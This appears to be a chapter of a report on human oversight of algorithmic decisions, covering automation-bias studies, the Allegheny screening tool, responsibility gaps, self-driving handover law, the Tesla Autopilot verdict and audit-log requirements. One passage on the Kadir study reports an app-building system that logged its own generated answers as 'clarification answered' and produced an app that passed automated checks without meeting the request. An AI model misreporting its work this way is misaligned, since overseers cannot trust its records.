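Automation bias produces two kinds of error. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, and commission errors when they act on a wrong output despite evidence against it. The officer who approves a mistaken suspension makes a commission error.

In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen had online participants predict how criminal defendants would behave, with or without a risk score. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, participants who received the algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. The recommendations also affected Black and white defendants differently when the risk was high. In another 2019 experiment, by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their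 predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice, which doesn't look like blind deference.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested deference more directly in three Dutch experiments published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants, including the 1,345 civil servants in the last experiment, did not follow the algorithm more than the expert.

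One of the earlier experiments did find selective adherence. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from software or a person. The civil servants didn't show this pattern, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had recently made them more alert to discrimination. These results are evidence against the idea that people defer more to software than to human experts. They are less reassuring about whether people will catch errors, because someone can defer too much to both.

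Differences between participants may explain some of the conflict between studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine experiments that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks, and gave them decisions in which they had no stake or expertise. The four that found no bias all tested specialists on tasks that fitted their work. Some studies of specialists doing realistic tasks did find bias, but the evidence was much weaker. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the recommendations properly, and an officer with 18 seconds per claim may also have little incentive to do so.

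*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Participants made an identification, received AI advice and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of trials and cadets in 3.9%. Training may explain the gap, but so may West Point's selection of cadets. Both rates may understate the problem in offices, because everyone in the experiment had to form a view before seeing the advice, and the study didn't measure omission errors.

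People with expertise can still misjudge an automated system's output when the stakes are real. Green cites an evaluation of live facial recognition in London in which police judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

### The child-welfare screeners of Allegheny County

A software fault in Pennsylvania let researchers see how trained staff treat wrong scores in real cases, which nobody could ethically have arranged as an experiment. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) analysed 11,802 referrals to Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline. Workers there decide whether to send a report of neglect or maltreatment for investigation ("screen in").

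From August 2016, a tool showed child welfare workers a risk score from 1 to 20. When the score for the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the screen labelled the case a mandatory screen-in, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to reject it. A fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, so it sometimes displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga and her co-authors recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made.

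The tool influenced the workers. Among cases whose correct score put them in the mandatory group, workers screened in 58% before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards. But they screened in only 66% of the cases labelled mandatory on screen, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

The workers screening cases responded much more strongly to scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose risk the tool had underestimated and around 30% of the others. When social workers then visited the families, they accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others. The screening workers had evidently identified real risk that the tool had missed.

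They showed only modest resistance to scores that were too high, which are the dangerous kind for a benefits claimant. They rejected 43% of the wrong mandatory labels, only nine percentage points more than the 34% they rejected among all mandatory labels. A wrong label did not always call for rejection, because the correct score might have been 17 or the phone call might have been alarming.

Even this modest resistance is far greater than that of the benefits officers in the earlier example. They objected to 4 of 1,000 suspensions, although the scores implied that about 180 of the claimants were honest. If they had rejected wrong scores at the Allegheny rate, they would have objected to about 77 of those 180 suspensions.

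De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers did as well as they did for two reasons. The workers could still open the county's records, which held the correct history even when the tool was using the wrong one, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool was introduced. Bainbridge had warned that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. De-Arteaga and colleagues likewise ask whether workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well. They have only retrospective data from one office, so they can't tell which of the two conditions mattered more.

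### When overrides do harm

Frequent overrides don't prove that oversight works. *Man and machine* reports studies in which judges often departed from algorithmic recommendations, and one in which some judges outperformed the algorithm. It also discusses a 2024 study of sentencing in which age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures from the advice. Green reports that judges in several American jurisdictions have often overridden recommendations for release to detain people.

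*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' review of over a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks. Working together reduced performance where the AI was better than the people and improved it where the AI wasn't.

A competent reviewer can make results worse. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 suspensions, of which 100 are wrong. An officer objects to 60 of the wrong ones and to 90 of the 900 right ones. The officer is six times as likely to object to a wrong suspension as to a right one, but has corrected 60 errors and introduced 90, raising the total from 100 to 130. If 300 of the suspensions had been wrong, an officer objecting at the same rates would have corrected 180 errors and introduced 70, reducing the total from 300 to 190.

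But if a wrongful suspension again counts five times as much as a month of undetected fraud, the first set of suspensions causes 500 units of harm without the officer and 290 with the officer. The review is then well worth having, even though it lowers the combined accuracy. So to tell whether its reviewers help, an agency needs to know both how often they object to right outputs and how often they object to wrong ones.

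### Green's argument against oversight policies

Green draws a broader conclusion from this sort of evidence. He argues that policies requiring human oversight have two flaws: people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them, and the policies legitimise faulty systems by appearing to have dealt with the faults. An agency proposes an algorithm, critics object that it makes mistakes, the agency adds a reviewer, and the objection loses its force while the algorithm goes on making the same mistakes. (The reviewer may also end up with the blame.)

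One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds the reasoning circular. There is no reason to consult a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, but if it is allowed to, someone has to be able to tell when it is wrong, and he doubts that judges can.

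He would require an agency to justify in writing that an algorithm suits the decision before adopting one, and to show that people can oversee it through experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to approve it. His model for local government is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

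Gaube and colleagues agree that oversight fails easily, that it may sometimes be humanly impossible, and that bad design gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. They respond by specifying what the overseer should achieve. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection is more demanding because the person has to notice a bad output. The most demanding goal is synergy, in which the person and the system together do better than either alone. A reviewer who falls short of synergy may still be useful. For example, someone who pays claims by hand while the system is down has achieved a handover, even if they are poor at spotting bad scores.

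They also spread oversight across several people. A frontline reviewer handles single outputs, developers watch performance over many cases, and compliance staff enforce legal duties. This helps with errors that can't be seen in any single case. An officer looking at one claim can't discover that the training data counted every investigation as fraud, but an analyst might, by comparing thousands of scores with what investigators eventually proved.

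The framework sets out what an agency should specify but does not yet show that an arrangement meeting the specification will work. Green calls the best achievable level of oversight an open empirical question and acknowledges the Allegheny results. The dispute is mostly about what an agency may do before it has evidence. Green's answer is better in the benefits agency's case, because the agency chooses the workload, controls the data and can run a trial, and a wrong guess would harm the claimant.

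Better oversight can't answer his remaining objection, which is to systems that shouldn't exist. If a government shouldn't score its citizens for some purpose, adding a skilled reviewer with plenty of time only makes the scoring easier to defend.

### How well the remedies work

The most popular remedies, explanations and training, have a disappointing record. Green reviews studies that found explanations often fail to improve people's use of predictions and can increase their trust in wrong ones. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

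There is better evidence for making people judge before they see the output. In a 2021 experiment with 199 online participants, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that forced people to think, including one that showed the AI's suggestion only after the person had made a decision. Compared with simply displaying a suggestion and an explanation, these designs reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it, and they helped people who enjoy effortful thinking the most. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) describes a trade-off, since people prefer and trust the designs that don't force them to decide first. An agency that chooses software by asking staff what they like may therefore choose the less effective design.

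Hiding the score isn't enough if a fraud queue contains only flagged claims, because the officer knows before opening a file that the system flagged it. The agency would have to mix in unflagged claims and conceal which are which. Officers can't make a complete decision in 18 seconds, so the agency might do this only for the claims it samples for blind review.

Planting test errors makes up for the rarity of real ones. In a 2005 laboratory study of visual search, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Airports already insert fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage to keep screeners alert and measure their performance. A benefits agency could similarly plant invented claims with wrong scores. It should also include some with correct scores, because otherwise an officer who objected to every claim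 would pass every test.

The measurements would be rough. If officers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated rate is 60%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. With one planted error per 100 claims, an officer who reviews 42 claims a day would need about six months to see 50 of them. The test therefore suits whole offices better than individuals. It also covers only the mistakes its designers thought of. Evidence from X-ray images may not apply to paperwork.

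Accountability itself may reduce automation bias, as social accountability did in research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues. The effect presumably depends on what people must account for, since an officer whose manager asks only how many claims they cleared has a reason to stop checking.

The evidence for workload limits is more indirect. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased overreliance, but these don't establish how many seconds an officer needs to decide a benefits claim safely. To set an initial limit, the agency could time careful officers as they decide claims without a score, then use the capacity formula to calculate how many claims it can send them. Officers might not use the time a limit gives them, so the agency would still need planted errors or blind reviews to see whether accuracy improved. For claims beyond the limit,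 it could hire more officers, keep paying benefits until an officer is free, or acknowledge that software is making the decision.

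## Who answers when control changes hands

An agency that lets software decide some claims on its own still needs someone to answer for the mistakes. Blame may fall on nobody, because no one meets the usual conditions for it, or entirely on whoever was closest when the system failed.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article about machines that learn. He started from the common view that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. The maker of a conventional machine usually can, but a learning machine changes its behaviour as it encounters new situations, and eventually neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to blame either of them, and that there is nobody else to blame.

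His argument is strongest for a single output. Nobody at the benefits agency could have foreseen that the model would give this claimant a score of 0.82. But even if nobody can answer for that score, whoever decided to suspend every claim at that level can answer for the rule if the score is calibrated, because they could have foreseen about 18 wrongful suspensions in every 100 and chosen a different rule.

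Many apparent responsibility gaps have a more ordinary explanation. Robodebt's averaging rule did not use machine learning and worked as officials had designed it to. Responsibility was hard to trace because many people had contributed and some had misled others. A real gap exists only if reasonable testing would not have revealed the error and the organisation had good reason to use the system. Even then, a court or tribunal can require the agency to explain the error and compensate the claimant without finding anyone morally at fault.

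### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described the opposite failure in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A human operator with little control over a system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation and its makers. Elish named this after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the crew suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made mistakes, but she argues that public accounts concentrated on them and paid too little attention to the automation, which had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned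 control to them in an emergency.

An organisation can create a moral crumple zone by trying to close a responsibility gap. If the benefits agency responds to critics by naming a reviewing officer for each claim, there is someone to blame for every suspension, however little control that officer has.

### When a monitor is to blame

A simple rule would hold monitors responsible whenever they miss a signal they could have detected. A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows both the appeal of this rule and its limits. An Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, was supposed to be watching the road but was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but gave no alert until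 0.2 seconds before.

Nobody can respond to an alert in 0.2 seconds, so Vasquez wasn't at fault for failing to act on it. But she could also have seen Herzberg herself, and the NTSB thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. It named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while prosecutors did not charge Uber, so an operator who is partly at fault can still bear more than her share of the blame.

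The rule is also too strict for monitors who do pay attention. If a monitor has a 95% chance of catching each detectable signal, independent of the others, the chance of missing at least one in 50 is about 92%, so almost everyone would eventually be at fault under the rule. "Detectable" should mean that a careful person with the same screen and workload would have been expected to notice the signal.

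An officer needs time, information and power to have effective authority over a returned claim. It is fair to blame a monitor only if the monitor had all three. That means having time to act on the signal while doing the rest of the job, enough information to tell the signal from a false alarm and to know what kinds of problem the system tends to miss, and the power to change the outcome without someone else's permission.

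Drivers often lack the necessary information. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 American owners of cars with driver assistance, 12 of them Tesla drivers. They had developed theories about what their cars could detect but had no good way to check them. One had concluded that his car would avoid only things that looked like cones.

A monitor who lacked something the job requires, such as time or attention, is excused only if someone else caused the lack. Vasquez, the safety driver, could have watched the road, so her own distraction does not excuse her. An officer whose agency allows only 11 seconds per claim does have an excuse. Excusing the officer leaves no gap in accountability as long as someone can find out which manager set the pace.

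### What overseers feel responsible for

Fair blame depends on what a person could really have done, but people's own sense of responsibility may depend on something else. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested this with an online experiment in which 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone.

Each participant watched ten videos of drone flights. In each video, a sound signalled that the drone was in trouble and the participant had to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI left all six actions available to one group and greyed out some for the other groups, leaving them four, two or one. In the first nine videos, the correct action was always available. In the last video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible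 they, the system and its developer were for the crash.

Participants with a single action felt less responsible than those in the other groups. They also felt that they knew less about the crash and had done less to cause it. But the groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt.

The paper's abstract reports that ratings of the AI's responsibility did not change between groups, but its results include a statistically significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that this effect was small. The number of actions accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings of the AI, compared with about 36% in participants' ratings of themselves. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly.

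Faas and colleagues conclude that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. The last video suggests that an apparent choice may be enough. Nothing could have saved the drone, so participants with six actions had no more power over that crash than those with one, yet they felt more responsible for it. (They had also made more mistakes in the earlier rounds, which may have affected their ratings.)

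For the benefits agency, this means an officer's sense of responsibility is poor evidence of control. An "object" button next to the "approve" button may make officers feel responsible for suspensions they had no time to examine. The experiment measured only how overseers judged themselves, so it doesn't show whom a court or the public would blame.

The group with a single action also made the best decisions in the first nine rounds. This was almost inevitable, because the AI was always right and they had no other option. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a human overseer at all if an AI can be trusted that far.

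### The request to take over a car

The law on automated driving describes handovers in unusual detail. Engineers grade driving automation from level 0 (fully manual) to level 5 (fully autonomous). At level 2, the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must watch the road continuously. At level 3, the system monitors the surroundings, and the driver must be ready to take over on request.

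*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems, an early form of level 3. These systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h. Amendments from January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h for cars that can also change lanes when making an emergency stop.

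While the system is active, it performs the whole driving task. It must also keep checking that the driver is available, using at least two signs from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking and deliberate head movements. If it cannot confirm this, it warns the driver. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a "transition demand", a request to take over. It must also issue one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

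The timing of other demands depends on their cause. For roadworks or bad weather that the system did not know about in advance, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. For a known event, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. If something in the system fails, it must issue the demand immediately.

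Normally, an unanswered demand leads to the following sequence:

| Time after the demand begins | What happens |
|---|---|
| At once | The driver gets a visual signal and a sound or vibration. The car's screens stop showing films and other distractions, and the system keeps driving. |
| By 4 seconds | The warning becomes stronger and, in a moving car, includes a physical signal such as vibration. |
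| From 10 seconds | The system begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings the car to a stop with its hazard lights on. |
| After the stop | The system switches off. The driver cannot reactivate it until the next time the car starts. |

At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, normally the most the manoeuvre should use, it needs another 163 metres to stop. A demand for the driver to take over would therefore have to come at least 524 metres before a motorway exit if the car kept its speed for exactly ten seconds and then braked.

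But the driver doesn't always get ten seconds before a hazard. At 130 km/h, the sensors must have a range of at least 150 metres, which the car covers in just over four seconds. If a stationary vehicle appears at that range, the system has to brake by itself. After a severe failure, the system may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately, although it must still try to return control safely.

If a driver responds to a demand to take over by holding the wheel, the system may switch off only once it has also confirmed, from the driver's gaze or head movements, that the driver is attentive. The driver can also take control by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. The rules are designed to leave no interval in which nobody is driving, so the system remains in charge until the driver takes over or the car stops.

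The regulation also reduces the risk of mode confusion. When the system switches off, the car must not automatically enter a lesser mode that still steers or controls the speed, because the driver could mistake it for full automation.

These are conditions for approving vehicles. National law still determines what the driver may do while the system is active and who is liable for a crash.

### The recorder in the car

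Each car must have a recorder, called the Data Storage System for Automated Driving, and the lane keeping system cannot start unless the recorder is working. The main events that it must store are:

- each activation of the system, and each deactivation by button, steering, braking or acceleration
- each transition demand and the reason for it, such as a planned event, a failure or an unavailable driver
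- any occasion when the system reduced or suppressed the driver's input
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre
- the start of a minimum risk manoeuvre
- collisions, severe failures and certain lane changes.

Each entry includes the date and time, accurate to within one second, and investigators must be able to identify the software version in use. The recorder must survive a serious crash and resist tampering. Anyone with lawful access can read the data through the car's standard diagnostic port. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. A proposed capacity of 2,500 entries, or about six months of use, appears in a footnote to the regulation.

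Suppose a car hits a barrier at 14:03:18. The recorder shows a transition demand for roadworks at 14:03:10 and a steering override at 14:03:16. The driver therefore had control for about the last two seconds. Without the override, the system would still have been driving, because its fallback manoeuvre could not normally begin until 14:03:20.

This information shows who had control, but not whether the driver could have avoided the barrier. At 130 km/h, the car travels 72 metres in two seconds. To judge the driver fairly, a court would also need to know the car's speed and position when the driver took over. The system may reduce or ignore a driver's steering or braking if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. The recorder must log this suppressed input, and the entry can protect a driver who tried to act.

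### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum approved two regulations on fully autonomous driving systems, one for approving vehicles and a parallel global technical regulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for such systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the approval rules cover cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles, so they apply to far more than lane keeping on motorways.

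Most of the new duties fall on manufacturers. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management systems, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and monitor its performance after release. The automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and the vehicle must have a recorder. The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations so that they still apply to automated vehicles, including those without driver controls.

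A passenger cannot take over a vehicle that has no steering wheel or pedals. Investigators would have less need to establish who was in control at a given second, and more need to examine how the manufacturer tested and monitored the system. Handovers will still matter in other vehicles, and Regulation 157 remains relevant to them. According to a Council of the EU document, the forum could amend that regulation, among other rules, at the same session.

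Reports differ on when the new rules take effect. WAM expected this to happen in about a month, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date fits the usual procedure for UN vehicle regulations, under which countries have six months to object.

### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses the question that Regulation 157 leaves to national law. It creates two roles. An authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible to the regulator for how the vehicle drives itself. A user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who could control it but isn't doing so.

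The Act divides responsibility between them as follows:

| Stage | The user-in-charge | The authorised entity |
|---|---|---|
| Before a transition demand | Is immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives | Answers to the regulator for the driving |
| During the transition period | Keeps that immunity but must prepare to take control | Must ensure that the vehicle continues to drive itself safely |
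| After the user takes control | Answers as an ordinary driver | Still answers for faults in the system or the handover |
| If the period ends without a takeover | Loses the immunity and can face prosecution as a driver | Must ensure that the vehicle deals safely with the failure to take over |

The arrangement in the last row prevents a responsibility gap because both parties can be held responsible at the same time. A driver who ignores a clear demand can face prosecution, and the company can still face penalties if the vehicle had no safe response. To get authorisation, the company must also show that people will be able to perceive a demand and have enough time to prepare. This gives the user-in-charge some protection against becoming a moral crumple zone.

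The immunity covers only offences that arise from the way the vehicle drives. The user-in-charge remains responsible for matters such as insurance and making sure children wear seat belts. Companies and their managers can commit a crime by giving the regulator false safety information or withholding information that matters to safety. The penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

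Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured self-driving vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer generally compensates the victims, who don't have to wait for a court to decide whether the driver or the manufacturer is liable. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The 2024 Act became law in May 2024, but ministers have to bring most of it into force in stages. In June 2025 the government announced pilots of self-driving taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and said it aimed to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027. Drivers can't rely on the sections on authorisation and immunity until those sections apply. Approval under Regulation 157 isn't enough by itself either. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* deals separately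 with the approval of a system and the listing of vehicles as self-driving in Great Britain.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The leading American verdict concerns a system under which the driver always had a duty to watch the road. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's level 2 system, engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured Dillon Angulo, both of whom were standing beside the SUV.

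In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and assessed compensatory damages at about $129 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

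The jury held McGee mainly responsible because he had taken his eyes off the road. But according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, it also decided that the way Tesla designed and released Autopilot had helped make his inattention possible. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed.

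The two sides also fought over data from the car. According to The Washington Post in August 2025, Tesla had said it did not have key data from the crash. A specialist for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent a copy to Tesla shortly after the collision. Tesla later located that copy on its servers. Its lawyers acknowledged that the company had handled the matter clumsily but denied that it had hidden evidence.

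Regulation 157 would have made part of this dispute less likely, because it requires a recorder whose data people can retrieve after a crash without relying on the manufacturer's servers. But it would not have required the car to keep video, and it leaves national law to decide who can see the data. The regulation also doesn't cover level 2 systems, which have separate UN rules in *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024).

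The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness caused the collision, not a defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs replied in September that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal is still pending, so the division of fault is not final.

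### From the road to the benefits office

An agency could borrow several features of these rules. Under Regulation 157, the car stops if the driver doesn't respond, which usually limits the danger, whereas an officer's failure to respond under the 24-hour rule causes the harm. If a wrongful suspension is the worse error, the agency's equivalent of the minimum risk manoeuvre is to keep paying until an officer has reviewed the claim.

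The agency could also check that an officer is available before returning a claim. If the only trained officer is on holiday, the claim should go to someone else, or the deadline should not begin. A click should not count as a takeover, just as a hand on the wheel does not. But the agency should not copy the car's eye tracking, because watching an officer's eyes would be intrusive and would show only that the officer had looked at the file, not that they had considered it.

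Britain's immunity for the user-in-charge also suggests that an officer should not answer for what the system did before the claim reached them, or for an error they had no reasonable time to find. The agency should answer for those errors, as the authorised entity does for a self-driving car. Ten seconds would be far too short a transition period for an officer, because reading a file takes much longer than glancing at the road.

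A benefits case differs from driving because it has no clear moment when control passes from one party to another. On the road, the rules can treat either the driver or the system as driving at each second, and the vehicle's recorder can show when this changed. In a benefits case, the score, the officer's silence and a rule that officials wrote a year earlier can all contribute to one suspension.

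A car crash is also an obvious failure that happens at a definite time. A wrongful suspension may look exactly like a correct one until the claimant appeals, and its harm grows with every missed payment. An officer who could not have prevented the suspension on day 1 may be able to end it on day 5, when the missing payslips arrive. If that officer leaves them unread until day 12, the officer should answer for the extra week, even though someone else caused the original suspension.

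In an administrative case, it therefore makes more sense to assign responsibility for each act or failure to act than to look for one person in control. The official who set the threshold answers for the errors it made likely, and the manager who set the workload answers for reviews too short to be useful. The officer answers for any evidence they had the time and power to consider. These responsibilities can overlap, and they don't have to add up to 100 percent as the Miami jury's percentages did.

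## What a record of authority must contain

A forum can assign responsibility for each act only if it can find out who acted, with what power and under what conditions. The benefits agency already has a log, because most software keeps one. An ordinary entry consists of an event, a time and a user. For the claim that scored 0.82, one entry might be "suspension approved, 14:02:21, officer 417".

Anyone reading that entry would think officer 417 stopped the payment, but the 24-hour rule would have stopped it anyway. The entry also doesn't show whether the officer could have objected, what was on the screen, or who decided that 180 claims should take about half an hour.

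Inaction is even harder to trace. If nobody opens a claim, the log shows only the score and then the suspension. A reader can't tell whether an officer was free to object, or whether the claim ever reached one.

The name of an event can also mislead. *Beyond Prompt-to-App* (Kadir, Liow and colleagues, 2026) examined the stored records of a system that turns teachers' written descriptions into classroom apps. Some events labelled "clarification answered" recorded answers that the system had produced itself, almost immediately after the user submitted the description. An investigator who relied on the label would wrongly conclude that the user had answered a question from the system.

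### Janssen's criterion

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, July 2026), a technical report on AI agents, sets out what a record must contain before anyone can establish a legally relevant fact from it. The report covers yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether protected data left an organisation, and excludes fairness, robustness and explainability, which require an evaluation or a pattern across many cases.

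A record E is enough to settle a question D if some procedure f, applied to E alone, gives the right answer in every case D covers. No such procedure exists if two histories leave the same record but require different answers.

Suppose a faulty update disables the officer's "object" button one morning for every claim that scores above 0.80. The officer approves the suspension of one of these claims that day without trying the button, so nobody notices the fault. The log entry is the same as it would be on a normal day, when the officer could have objected. A procedure that uses only the log must therefore give the same answer for both days about whether the officer could have objected, and it will be wrong about one of them, however well the agency protects the log from tampering.

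Janssen concludes that the record must contain, explicitly or in some equivalent form, both typing, which assigns each event to a legal category, and the relation on which the answer depends, such as which grant of authority covered an action.

Recording the type of each action matters because software and law often use different words. The payment software may call the agency's action a "hold". If the law entitles claimants to notice of a suspension but not of a brief administrative delay, a reader has to be able to tell whether the hold was a suspension or a delay.

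One of Janssen's questions is whether a human was able to intervene, which depends on whether someone had the authority to stop the decision and enough time to use it. To answer this, the agency's record would have to classify the pending suspension as one that an officer could stop, identify the officer, and state when the period for objecting began and ended. An auditor could then see that officer 417 received the claim at 13:50 and had until 09:00 the next day to object.

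The word "usable" brings back some of the judgement Janssen meant to exclude. An auditor could establish that the officer had about 19 hours in theory but, in practice, a 35-minute slot for 180 claims. To judge whether that was enough time to find a mistake, the auditor would also need to know how long a careful officer takes, which the record of one case can't show.

Another question is whether delegated authority was valid when someone used it. An auditor has to check that somebody had granted the authority, that nobody had revoked it, that it covered the action and that it was in force at that moment. Logs often contain something that resembles an answer, because they note that the system permitted an action. Suppose the agency's director withdraws officer 417's power over suspensions at noon, but nobody updates the software until the evening. The log shows a permitted approval at 14:02,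 when the officer no longer had any legal authority to give it. An auditor could discover this only by comparing the time of the approval with the times of the grant and the withdrawal. (The check becomes harder when AI agents pass part of their authority on to other agents.)

Janssen claims only that typing and relations are necessary. A record can have both and still be incomplete, selective or false. Even a perfect record would not make up for an incompetent reviewer or an intervention that came too late.

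The argument is sound but partly true by definition. Janssen assumes a log that lacks the crucial information, then shows that nobody can recover the answer from it. Real auditors can ask for the staff rota, the letter of delegation and the text of the rule, and may be able to work out the rest. Janssen accepts that the criterion would be trivial if the records organisations already keep had both features.

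A planned experiment would test this criterion on three panels of practitioners from fields such as data protection and audit. All three would consider the same cases and could answer yes, no or "cannot determine". The first panel would have only an action log, the second would also have a graph showing how events derived from one another, and the third would have a record with both the relations and the legal categories. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion would be false or trivial.

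Janssen had not yet recruited anyone and reported no results. It would not be surprising if the panel with the fullest record did best, since it sees more of the answer. It would be more useful to learn how often people with only a log admit that they can't tell, and how often they guess.

### What existing proposals would record

The Dynamic Authority Reversal framework includes a log called the Reversal Register. *Human–AI Handovers* gives each entry seven fields:

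- the authority state in force
- the trigger that led to that state
- the thresholds that applied
- the people and systems involved
- the explanations the system gave
- the actions that people and systems took
- the outcome, if anyone knows it.

These fields nearly meet Janssen's criterion. The state field shows what kind of decision it was, and the trigger and thresholds show why the system was in charge. In a public agency, the register would be part of the official record, and a claimant could request the documentation of her case for an appeal.

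The register would still leave gaps in the benefits case. It gives the value of a threshold but not the name of the person who set it, which a reader would have to find in the responsible committee's documents. An entry can also cover a whole batch of decisions, so a single entry might cover all 180 claims and not show the 11 seconds. The preprint does call for systems to log "dwell time", but this means how long an authority state has lasted, which could already have been three weeks when the officer opened this file.

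Kadir and colleagues propose keeping a record when one stage of a system passes its work to the next. They traced six app-building attempts made from three accounts. One user asked for an app to help students think critically about originality and any contribution from AI. The system classified the request as "retrieval practice" and produced flashcards. The app scored 95 on an automated packaging and security check with a pass mark of 60, although notes from an earlier check included a request for manual review. Neither check established that the app did what the user had requested.

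Their remedy, which they call a handoff accountability contract, has six fields. The benefits agency could use it for the mistake in its fraud model, whose builders had counted every investigation as fraud:

| Field | Entry for the fraud model |
|---|---|
| Original commitment | Find fraudulent claims |
| Change | "Fraud" now means that an investigator opened a file |
| Who or what made the change | The data team |
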